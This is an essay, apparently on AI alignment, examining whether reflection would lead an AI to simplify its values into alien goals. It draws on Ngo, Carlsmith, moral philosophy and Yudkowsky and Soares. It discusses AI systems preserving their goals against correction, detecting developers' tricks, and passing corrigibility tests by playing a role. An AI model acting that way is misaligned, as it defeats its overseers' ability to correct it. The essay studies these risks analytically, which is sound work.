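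Conservatism is one reason to doubt that a model would simplify its values into an alien goal. A model would start with goals related to its training tasks, and judged by those goals, a universe of squiggles would be alien and unwelcome. Ngo expects early general AIs to be more conservative than people, if anything. Human brains are much smaller than artificial networks could be and learn from much less data, so people need simplicity more.

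In the toy model, a series of small steps can't take an agent to values it would have refused to adopt in one jump. The agent takes a step only if this reduces complexity by more than λ times the number of judgements the step changes. Summed over all the steps, the total reduction is therefore more than λ times the total number of changes. The first and last sets of values can't differ on more judgements than that total, so the agent would also have made the whole jump at once. If its values can be simplified by at most 5 units of complexity, it can never change more than 5/λ judgements. A real agent could escape this limit if λ fell as the agent changed, or if new concepts made its old values more complex to state.

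Ngo's other reason is that the simplest values may not be about molecules. Even a superintelligence would presumably describe the world at many levels, with concepts for cells, people and economies as well as atoms. "Maximize power" might then be about as simple as "maximize squiggles", and it is much closer to what the model started with. In the toy model, a squiggle principle with a complexity of 1 unit that loses all ten judgements never beats an equally simple principle that loses three. Ngo thinks "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as simple, for roughly the same reason. This argument gives some reason to worry less about squiggles, but it does much less to ease the worry about power.

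Ngo has since made a more sympathetic case for squiggles, arguing that intelligence involves compressing what you know, and that because beliefs and goals are hard to separate, the pressure that compresses beliefs should compress goals as well. He still finds one objection convincing, which is that AIs would give up some capability to keep their current goals, though he calls this an intuition and says it mostly counts against squiggles in particular. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he asked a defender of the scenario how likely a misaligned superintelligence would be to primarily value squiggles. The defender said about one in four, but added that he had never considered the question before and might be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

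### What conservatism protects

Ngo has also revised what he means by conservatism. In a later comment, he credited Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, with showing him that he had conflated two ideas. The first is that a growing agent has some obligation to the interests of existing agents, and the second is that large agents form by merging smaller ones rather than by creating new ones beneath them. Ngo now mainly uses the term for the first idea.

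Ideas about agents may also apply to the values within a single model. Richard Ngo, writing under the username ricraz in *ricraz's shortform*, regards the difference between a simple habit and an agent as gradual, and he thinks simple habits can combine into something that pursues goals. In *Richard Ngo's shortform*, he also calls the principles of agency "scale-free", which means that what holds for people making a bargain may also hold for the parts of a single mind.

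His example of such a bargain has Alice and Bob merging into one expected-utility maximizer. Suppose that they both want cake and that every slice is worth as much as the last. Their joint utility is

U = w·a + (1 − w)·b,

where a and b are their shares and w is the weight on Alice's interests. If w is above ½, U is highest when Alice gets the whole cake. If it is below ½, Bob gets all of it. At exactly ½ the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and will give all of it to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. As Ngo points out, this gives both of them a reason to mislead the other while they bargain. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a gamble between two options to both of the options themselves, and the loser would want to back out anyway. What they want is an agent that values fairness between them, and a weighted average of their utilities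 has no room for that.

The same arithmetic applies to honesty and approval. If a model gives them a single exchange rate and keeps facing trade-offs at about the same rate, it will sacrifice the same one every time, even though both are still in U. Garrabrant responds by rejecting the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, because he thinks a rational agent should be able to keep commitments about how it makes decisions. An agent that could make and keep such commitments among its drives might have a settled policy without always favoring the strongest one.

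### Why care about the generator?

A commenter called Thane objected that an agent would have no reason to systematize its values. Suppose it values X, Y and Z for their own sake and works out that a simple value W would generate all three. Replacing them with W would make no difference if W always agreed with them, and the agent's current values would count against the change if W sometimes disagreed. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if it had a separate drive to systematize, strong enough to outweigh many of its other values combined. Thane had earlier sketched how training might instil such a drive. A half-trained system may have no concept of what its training is for, only a set of habits that each work in certain situations. Training might then give it an overriding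 drive to work out what purpose those habits serve and to pursue that purpose. Thane still found this story plausible but convoluted, and thought a simpler explanation made it unnecessary.

The simpler explanation is that people translate their values between levels of description. If *l* is a detailed state of the world, *h* a coarse summary of it, and u the agent's utility over detailed states, then the value of the summary is

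u′(h) = E[u(l) | h],

the average value of the detailed states that fit it. An agent that loves Alice and Bob and is planning at the scale of nations would ask how well the two of them tend to do in rich countries and in poor ones, and might start working to improve the economy. For an ideal agent the economy would remain a means. Humans forget where the translation came from and start to care about the summary for itself, which Thane put down to the way human values never stop being learned.

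Ngo replied that the lower-level values change while the agent works out the higher-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with theology. Darwin gave them a new concept and also showed them that the old one had never quite made sense. In the same way, someone with a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and no definite answer to what counts as a lie. The objection works only if the lower-level values X, Y and Z are clear enough to check the higher-level value W against. Where they aren't, adopting W doesn't overrule them.

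Thane answered that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then act rather than freezing, so one can model them as maximizing the sum of two utility functions, u₁ + u₂. Ngo thinks this only moves the gap to the choice of scale for each function, which the sum depends on. Rules conflict in only a small fraction of situations, so slightly different scales can match the same everyday behaviour but give opposite answers when the rules conflict. If Ngo is right, this also supports premise 3, since such small differences could send an agent one way or the other.

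Ngo and Thane also discussed a simpler case, in which a person wants a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Thane argued that learning what the gear does in the machine gives that person no reason to want anything else. Ngo asked what counts as the same gear if it wears down and repairs itself until none of the original atoms remain. "The gear that drives the piston" might then be a much simpler thing to care about than "this gear". Thane saw this as discovering what you had valued all along rather than changing your values.

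Ngo's argument is easier to see when an agent's picture of the world is badly wrong. He gives the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round. To keep exactly the same goal, that person would have to maintain a model of an imaginary flat world just to define it. It would be simpler to replace the goal with one like reaching the poles or going into space, but the old goal doesn't determine which.

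By the end, Ngo agreed with Thane that an agent has no reason to change a value that is well defined, conflicts with none of its others and rests on an accurate picture of the world. He still held that agents will systematize to the extent that they value simplicity, and to the extent that their picture of the world is incomplete and they want preferences that cover many situations. Thane replied that a taste for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it was changing, and that the simplest values are no values at all, as in the bottom row of the toy table. Simplicity alone is therefore a poor reason for an agent to rewrite itself, and Ngo's case depends mainly on his argument about gaps in the agent's picture of the world.

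Thane's objection has less force against gradient descent, which can change an agent's values without the agent having a reason to change them. Thane replied that the evidence for systematization comes from humans doing moral philosophy, and human brains aren't trained the way networks are. This is a good reason to run experiments on networks, but it doesn't show that simplicity bias leaves values unchanged. Another commenter accepted Ngo's account for training but doubted it for self-reflection, because an AI that suddenly became able to modify itself might change for idiosyncratic reasons and without the guard rails that humans have.

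A newly trained model does have these gaps, because its drives have only had to cover the situations it was trained on. But an agent can fill a gap without finding a simple principle. As another commenter suggested, it can add a special case, so that rule X takes priority over rule Y in this situation, and keep adding exceptions as it meets new situations. The agent would then have revised its drives, as premise 2 predicts, but its values would be more complicated than before.

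## Whether reflection must simplify values

Several moral philosophers think that careful people should refine their values case by case, like an agent that keeps adding exceptions to its rules. If they are right, reflection could leave an AI with many detailed values, and its humanlike drives would be less likely to turn into a single strange goal. Human beings are the only reflective agents with a long record to examine, so their example matters here, even though people can't rewrite their own brains.

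### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a man named Giovanni who believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit with money that could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Giovanni has to give up one of these beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

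The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to proceed, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with your considered judgements, the ones you make calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, you may change either, and you continue until they fit. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*, because further reflection no longer gives you a reason to change anything. In the "wide" version, as Baumberger and Brun describe it, background theories must also support the result.

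The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats judgements as expressions of a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of it. This seems to favour judgements, since a principle that misdescribes the outlook has failed. But Rawls thought that someone who met an attractive theory might revise his judgements to match it, even if it didn't fit them perfectly at first. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method needs such revision because many contradictory judgements often remain after people drop those that came from bad information, faulty deductions or self-interest, which they do readily.

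Reflective equilibrium doesn't set the number of principles. Rawls arrived at two principles of justice, ranked one above the other, and thought that a list of principles with no ranking was only half a theory. He didn't assume that anyone would reach a final equilibrium, or that there was only one to reach.

### The philosophical case for many values, and against it

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning kindness and not harming others, and that none of them derives from the rest. Each counts for or against an act, and another can outweigh it. For example, you should break a promise to meet a friend if that lets you prevent a serious accident. But if keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else, Ross thought you should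 obviously keep it. He offered no formula for when a promise gives way, and thought fitting the moral facts mattered more than having a neat theory.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics to be simple, and suggested that people might need as many ethical concepts as they find they need. Moral theorists tend to work with very general concepts such as "good" and "right". Calling an act "treachery" conveys roughly what someone did as well as that it was bad. Williams thought modern people already had too few concepts of this kind.

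Jonathan Dancy rejects even a list like Ross's. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles. On this view, a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. If you then learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy would say that you no longer have that reason, so nothing needs to outweigh it. A critic can propose a better principle, such as "return things to people who are entitled to them", but Dancy replies that nothing guarantees that such corrections will ever end.

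Henry Sidgwick made the classic case on the other side in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He went through the rules of ordinary morality, trying to state each precisely. Most people agree that you should keep your promises, but they disagree or hesitate about promises obtained by fraud, promises made before circumstances changed, and promises to someone who has since died and can't release you. Sidgwick found that people who try to settle such cases tend to ask what would do the most good. He concluded that utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much happiness as possible, supports most ordinary rules and settles the conflicts between them. Without a principle like this, a person who treats two similar cases differently can't show that the reason was anything but habit or self-interest. A present-day utilitarian would tell Giovanni to give up the second belief and donate the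 money.

Sidgwick's own reflection, however, left him with more than one principle. He also found it reasonable for a person to pursue his own happiness above all, and could not show that this always agreed with pursuing everyone's happiness.

Sidgwick's complaint is partly about inconsistency, but an agent can be consistent without having simple values. Its utility function can be arbitrarily long and irregular. Someone who could always judge as Ross recommends, and whose judgements never conflicted, would satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without being able to state a rule.

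Keeping preferences consistent is hard when outcomes are compared one pair at a time. With 100 possible outcomes there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare, and a few careless comparisons can create a cycle. Giving each outcome a score takes only 100 numbers and rules cycles out. This is a practical reason to systematize, but the scores need not follow any simple pattern. An AI with a large memory might therefore need short principles less than a person does.

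Simplicity would need its own justification. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to apply physics' standard of simplicity to values if, unlike orbits, they have no independent truth to track. He also asks why consistency should eliminate other values when it could be one value among many. He thinks there may be more to say for giving consistency a special place, though he doesn't say it there. Either way, an agent that gives simplicity very little weight against conservatism isn't making a mistake it would discover on reflection.

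### What people say about harmless offences

If reflection tends to simplify values, highly educated people might appeal to fewer kinds of moral consideration than other people do, because they have had more practice at justifying their views. Haidt, Koller and Dias found a pattern like this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), based on interviews with 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. In each city, they interviewed 30 richer and 30 poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and 30 richer and 30 poorer children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were university students.

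The interviewers told stories in which someone did something offensive but harmless. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. After each story the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the listener. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for another country to have this custom.

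The table gives the results for adults, averaged over the five stories. The last column is the share of people's explanations that appealed to harm, rights, justice or freedom of choice.

| Adults | Would be bothered | Stop or punish | Wrong in any country | Cited harm, rights or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 65% | 19% | 14% | 59% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 73% | 63% | 63% | 16% |
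| Porto Alegre, students | 44% | 34% | 29% | 39% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 63% | 57% | 64% | 23% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 35% | 26% | 37% |
| Recife, poorer | 61% | 63% | 70% | 15% |

The Philadelphia students reported being bothered more often than either group of Brazilian students, but they were the least likely to want anyone stopped. The poorer groups appealed more to duty and respect, or restated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog."

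Perceptions of harm don't explain the gap, since Haidt and colleagues found no significant difference between classes or cities in how often adults thought that somebody was hurt. The groups differed in which reaction better predicted their judgments. Among the students and the richer Philadelphia children, whether someone saw a victim predicted whether they would condemn an act regardless of the country it happened in better than whether the act bothered them (the two matched the verdict in 66% and 55% of cases). In the seven groups that moralized most, being bothered was the better predictor, matching in 70% of cases compared with 56% for seeing a victim.

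Haidt has since summarized the result by saying that social class made much more difference than country. But the richer and poorer participants also differed in other ways. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were black, and the two groups mostly belonged to different religions. The researchers also recruited adults in different ways in different cities. An interview of about 25 minutes can show which reasons people give, but not how they came to have them. The students may have reached a narrower morality through reflection, or may have learned it from the people around them. If they learned it, the study is evidence about education and culture, and only weak evidence about what reflection does by itself.

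The students still illustrate what systematizing might look like in practice. Their disgust remained but lost most of its influence over their verdicts, much as a drive would if fixed weights made it lose every trade-off.

### Why people simplify morality

Ngo thinks people most want to systematize their preferences about morality and rarely want to do so about food, and he warns against expecting AIs to behave like human moralists. A commenter on his essay doubted that even humans typically have this urge. The commenter argued that science taught some people to look for general laws, and that they then applied the habit to their values. The commenter cited Haidt's findings and David Chapman, a writer on religion who argues that traditional cultures mostly had customs without a system of reasons behind them. Chapman sees religious fundamentalism as a modern movement that supplies those reasons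 to compete with secular people who keep asking for them.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, has asked why people simplify morality at all, and suggests four possible answers:

- People want to reason explicitly about their values, and human symbolic reasoning can only handle simple definitions.
- Moral philosophers compete for status, and their peers judge a theory by how simple it is and how many intuitions it preserves.
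- People show one another that they hold approved values, which is easier when the values are easy to state.
- People carry over a taste for simple explanations from science, where it works well, to values, where it may not.

He wasn't sure how any of this applies to AI. If the first answer is right, a system that can reason with longer definitions would probably simplify less. The third might apply if developers reward a model for explaining itself briefly to the people who check its work. The fourth seems the most likely to carry over, because language models learn from a lot of writing by people who have the habit. A model might then learn to treat simplicity as a mark of good moral thinking, as a philosophy student does, even if no general law makes reflection simplify values.

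Growing skill can also make rules more complicated. The chess player Josh Waitzkin describes starting with fixed values for the pieces and general principles for coordinating them. He then learned exceptions, which eventually became principles themselves. For example, rooks and bishops work better together than rooks and knights, but a queen and knight tend to be stronger than a queen and bishop. The commenter who raised this example compared moral judgement to a skill whose rules become finer with experience.

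Another commenter objected that chess has one overriding aim, winning. This seriously weakens the analogy as an argument against simple final goals, because a chess player's judgements about knights are instrumental and can become ever more detailed while the final goal stays just as simple. The first commenter replied that learning works the same way whether the feedback comes from an objective result or from the learner's own sense that things went well. That may explain how a person's moral rules become more detailed, but the chess analogy can't settle whether those rules serve one underlying value or several, which is what Sidgwick and Ross disagree about.

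People who seem to have systematized their values may not really have done so. One commenter on Ngo's essay often suspected that self-described hardcore utilitarians' verbal reasoning conflicted with their other motives and sometimes suppressed them. Another compared writing down a simple rule as your values to drawing a map. The commenter said the old values remain, and you will probably feel bad if you follow the rule against them.

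Human experience is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against the view that reflection simplifies values. If few utilitarians have changed what motivates them, human examples of extreme simplification are rarer than philosophical writing suggests. But people may have kept their many values partly because they can't delete them, unlike an AI that could edit its own weights.

### Where human reflection has gone far from common values

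Some people do follow an argument to an extreme conclusion. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, someone who never exists avoids all pain and is deprived of no pleasure, so never existing is better. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out, a position called universal antinatalism.

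Benatar supports the asymmetry with the common judgement that we have a duty not to create a child whose life would be all suffering, but no duty to create a happy one. He reasons from such judgements to a conclusion that would end the human species if everyone acted on it. This supports the claim that reflection can lead from familiar values to conclusions most people would reject. But many readers who can't say what is wrong with the argument treat its conclusion as a reason to reject a premise, as Rawls's method permits. Weighing judgements about particular cases alongside principles makes such extreme conclusions less likely, though a reasoner who distrusts those judgements loses that protection.

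Readers can recognize antinatalism as a version of their own concern about suffering, with most other concerns removed, so it isn't an alien goal in the sense used here. A recognizable goal can evidently still have drastic consequences.

Falling fertility is good evidence that drives can stop producing results they once produced when circumstances change, but poor evidence that reflection turns those drives into something else. Worldwide, women had about five children each in the 1950s and now have a little over two. In South Korea the figure was 0.72 in 2023. This is a dramatic departure from what natural selection favoured, but few people arrived at it by reflecting on whether children matter. Contraception, schooling, paid work and the cost of housing changed their options, and they chose differently with much the same desires.

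Reflection has also changed people's values in ways that many would endorse. In the same discussion of Ngo's essay, Dai suggested that concern for others begins with upbringing and social reward, and that systematizing more plausibly plays a role when people extend that concern beyond their family or tribe. Someone who asks why cruelty to a foreigner should matter less than cruelty to a neighbour is looking for a broader principle, and may end up with values that cover more people and lose very little.

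### One person, several endpoints

The people in these examples may have begun with different values. Carlsmith argues that one person could also reach different endpoints. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, after learning all the relevant facts and thinking carefully. But there are many ways to idealize a person, and the order in which you learn the facts may affect what you end up wanting, even if you eventually learn them all.

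Suppose Giovanni's confidence is 9 that he must save the drowning child, 5 that he may buy the suit, and 6 that the two cases don't differ. He is about to have two experiences. Working in a malaria clinic will lower his confidence in the second belief by 3. Hearing a good argument that people owe more to those in front of them will lower his confidence in the third belief by 3. After the first experience, he notices that the three beliefs conflict and drops the weakest.

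| Order | Confidence when he notices the conflict | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then argument | Suit 2, no difference 6 | Buying the suit |
| Argument, then clinic | Suit 5, no difference 3 | The claim that the cases don't differ |

The second experience then changes nothing, because his remaining beliefs no longer conflict. If he had waited for both experiences, the figures would have been 2 and 3, and he would have given up buying the suit in either order. The order matters because he settles the question early and does not reopen it. An agent that kept a record of its discarded views could compare them again, but one that had removed them from its weights might be unable to, so self-modification could make the accidents of premise 3 permanent.

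Gathering all the evidence first won't always help, because people can also be conflicted about how to reflect. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, containing no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. Should his ideal self read it? After reading it he would say yes, but someone brainwashed into a paperclip maximizer would also approve of the brainwashing if it had made him do so. A person's approval of the process that changed his values is therefore very weak evidence that the process was a good one.

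Carlsmith allows that the paths might converge, so that anyone who avoided obvious missteps would end up in roughly the same place whatever the order. Even if they don't, he expects some agreement, and he doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If he is right, human reflection supports premise 3 more than premise 4, since the endpoints vary but mostly avoid goals unconnected to what the person cared about at the start.

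Carlsmith's confidence fades as his idealized self becomes more powerful. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can only tell him that the patterns are a bit like happiness, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his successor has seen something precious or gone wrong. He concludes that he doesn't have to defer, because the fact that he would come to want the machines is just one more fact about himself, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

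An AI could take the same attitude to its own future values if it could foresee them. If it disliked the values that further reflection would give it, it could stop reflecting or choose a path that kept more of its present drives. Giovanni had no warning, because each of his steps looked like an ordinary correction when he took it.

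## Why reflection would not lead an AI back to human values

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI examining its own values would repair only what it considered a fault, and that it would judge faults by its existing preferences. This argument, the first half of premise 3, answers some people's hope that a capable enough AI would understand what its developers were trying to make, see where training had fallen short, and repair itself.

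### Judging a change by the values you have

Natural selection didn't leave people with a desire to spread their genes above all else, as the example of sperm and egg banks illustrates. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it didn't leave them wanting to have that desire either. So a woman who reflects on what kind of parent to be may decide to be more patient, or to have a third child, but she is very unlikely to decide to devote her life to donating eggs. Biologists know what evolution selected their ancestors for, and knowing this doesn't make them less fond of their children.

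Like the biologist, an AI that came to understand its developers' wishes would have learned a fact about its origins. That fact would give it a reason to change only if it already cared about what its developers wanted.

In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two changes of taste. In an old joke, a man is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke works because his only objection to eating spinach is that he dislikes it, and that objection would disappear if he liked it. A pill that made you enjoy murder is different. You would be happy with the result after taking it, but you decide whether to take it beforehand, when you still object to murder.

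The same reasoning fits the notation of expected utility. An agent with utility function U that is thinking of replacing it with V compares

E[U | it pursues V from now on] with E[U | it pursues U from now on].

The AI judges both futures by its current goal, U, and ignores how good they would be according to V. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Suppose it expects to bake a thousand if it keeps this goal and none if it adopts human flourishing as its goal instead. It keeps its current goal because that leads to more giant cheesecakes.

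If an AI that wants to make cheesecakes is repeatedly overconfident about the results of biology experiments, it has a reason to correct its overconfidence, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal, including making cheesecakes. An observer might call both the overconfidence and the desire for cheesecakes defects, but only the overconfidence is a defect by the AI's own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to ask why such a clever machine doesn't get bored. They answer by asking why you don't break free of loving your family. Boredom is another drive, and an AI may not have it, or may get bored by quite different things.

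Some people have suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers could trick an AI into rewriting itself to want a wonderful future by convincing it that it already wants one. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they answer that an AI able to rebuild itself that reliably could probably detect the trick. The trick also depends on a false belief, which is the kind of flaw the AI has most reason to look for.

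This reasoning applies equally to good goals and strange ones. An AI that cared about people would refuse to become indifferent to them for the same reason that the cheesecake AI refuses to give up cheesecakes. The argument so far therefore implies a bad outcome only for an AI that starts out with alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to show how humanlike drives could turn into alien goals.

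### How an AI might discard its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a heuristic, a rough stand-in for working out how much a piece of information is worth. They argue that an AI might come out of training with a curious impulse but without the emotions that would make it fond of that impulse. Once it could work out the value of information directly, it could correctly conclude that it no longer needed the impulse, and remove it.

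In decision theory, the value of information is how much better you expect to do by choosing with the information than without it. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two methods. Method A is worth 10 units for certain. Method B is worth 20 if it works and 4 if it doesn't, with equal probability. B's average is 12, so without further information the agent picks B. Now suppose a test would reveal whether B will work. If B will work, the agent picks B and gets 20. Otherwise, the agent picks A and gets 10. The average with the test is 15, so the test is worth 15 − 12 = 3 units, and the agent should run it if doing so uses up less than 3 units.

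Information that can't change any decision has zero value under this definition. Many people would love to know what a dinosaur's call sounded like, even though nobody's plans depend on it. An agent that replaced its curiosity with a calculation of this value would still run useful tests, but it would lose interest in the dinosaur's call.

However, Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that this definition assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake. If the agent cares about knowing things, the calculation leaves out something it wants, so the agent has no reason to replace its curiosity with the calculation. The example therefore depends on the agent's attitude to its own curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that an agent *may* lack people's fondness for their own curiosity, because AIs work so differently from people.

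Some writers think an AI could lose its kindness the way it could lose its curiosity, perhaps in a single afternoon of reflection, but this needs more argument than they give it. An agent can drop curiosity without losing much because something else does the same job. Kindness has a replacement only if the agent regards it as a means to something, such as good ratings from users. An agent could also let its kindness go if it treated it as a taste, like a dislike of spinach. But an agent that wants other people to be well, and not just the warm feeling of helping them, would object to losing its kindness as you would object to taking a pill that made you want to murder people.

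### Would a smarter mind discover moral truth?

One objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the possibility that some values are correct. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks. On this view, an AI that reflects well enough should find out that cruelty is wrong, just as it should find out the mass of the electron.

The philosopher Leonard Dung sets out the strongest version of this case in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, crediting it to Olle Häggström. It has three assumptions:

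- There are objective moral truths.
- Moral truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism.

Together they imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both views have substantial support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% did the same for internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

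Peter Railton, a moral realist, has a different reason for optimism. Dung reports that Railton suspects that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, based partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a generally intelligent system that is insensitive to moral considerations, even though it's possible in principle.

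The usual reply to the idea that reflection would lead an AI back to human values is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but it could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a stronger desire, or an agent might be extremely good at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

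Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be an excellent planner. People fear what an AI could do by planning well, and calling its goals irrational wouldn't make it less capable.

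Yudkowsky has sometimes made a stronger claim. His statement of the orthogonality thesis, in a list of propositions that the economist Caplan (2016) answered on his blog, includes the claim that moral internalism is false. Dung argues that the thesis doesn't need this. He gives the example of a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but doesn't care at all about behaving well. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do anything, since on their view a sincere judgement would move him. An internalist would therefore say that an AI that declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips was never making a moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

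This seems a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral. It is a weaker answer to Railton, because the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says it doesn't cover how easy any particular combination of intelligence and goals would be to build. Dung finds some evidence that goals and abilities can vary independently in practice. Developers can train systems to be very good at maximizing almost any reward, including a meaningless one, and game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points. But he leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If not, having those abilities would limit which goals a system could have.

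### Learning a goal from the people who set it

The philosopher Steve Petersen offers a route to ethical AI that doesn't need moral facts. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he begins by noting that most goals are vague. An AI told to maximize paperclips has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because there is no paper left. Nobody can program all the answers in advance, so the AI has to work out its own final goal, and it needs a standard for doing so. If it checks its goal against some deeper aim, that aim was its final goal all along, and if it checks it against nothing, the choice is arbitrary. Petersen's answer is coherence, which means making the AI's beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal fit together.

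Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and because software can copy and split itself, there is no sharp line for an AI between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks an AI is connected in the same way to the designers who gave it its goal, so it would interpret the goal according to their intentions. Designers who asked for paperclips, for example, wanted ones that people could use. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, and an agent that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is doing something close to ethics.

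The backward step is the weak part of Petersen's argument, and he presents it as his own addition to premises that Bostrom accepts. An agent wants its goals achieved, so it has a reason to make its successors share them, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Children know their parents' ambitions for them and often choose other careers. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and his argument doesn't cover an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly.

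He is right about the gaps, though, as Ngo was. The comparison between U and V assumes that U covers every case. Where it doesn't, a model that already gives some weight to its users' intentions might use those intentions to fill the gaps.

### Reflection and kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people often seem to become kinder as they grow older and think more, and that wiser people may be more likely to settle an inner conflict in favour of kindness. But they say this is only a fact about some humans. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous, and they see little reason to believe that he would come to value friendship if he were cleverer still or could edit his own brain. They also compare addiction to a series of self-modifications, each of which makes the next more likely, and expect more cases like it if people could rewrite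 their own minds.

On their account, human reflection tends towards kindness because kindness is already one of the drives in conflict. Someone torn between revenge and making peace has a wish for peace that reflection can strengthen. They suggest that an AI's conflicts might be between stranger drives. For example, whatever leads some chatbots to encourage users' psychotic delusions may sometimes conflict with whatever leads them to make things up. An AI would use its other drives to settle that conflict, and if kindness isn't among them, there's no reason for it to prevail.

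Serial killers are rare, so the example shows only that reflection doesn't guarantee kindness. An AI would be more like the killer than like most people only if it lacked something most people have. Yudkowsky and Soares say that by default AIs have none of the human motivational machinery.

### Preferences learned from human writing

Language models are the hardest case for that claim. Early humans had no concept of a gene, so natural selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model learns from a great many passages in which people are ashamed of their spite, wish they were more patient, or treasure their curiosity. These are second-order preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. If training gives a model some of them as its own, it will judge changes to itself by a partly human standard. The comparison with evolution would then fail where Yudkowsky and Soares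 most need it, and a model that acquired curiosity might also learn to value being curious.

Bostrom thinks that an AI copied in detail from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, though he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy, since it learns from what people wrote and not from how their brains work. Bostrom also lists exceptions to his rule that agents protect their final goals. One is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Such an agent would have a reason to make itself more compassionate. People do something similar when they decide to have a child they expect to come to love for its own sake.

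Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a model's humanlike words reveal much. They warn that a model trained to predict human text might pass tests of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, by playing a role. In the summer of 2025 they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it answered that it would like to remember past conversations and be better at picking up on emotion. They give this answer little weight because language models will also say they are hungry.

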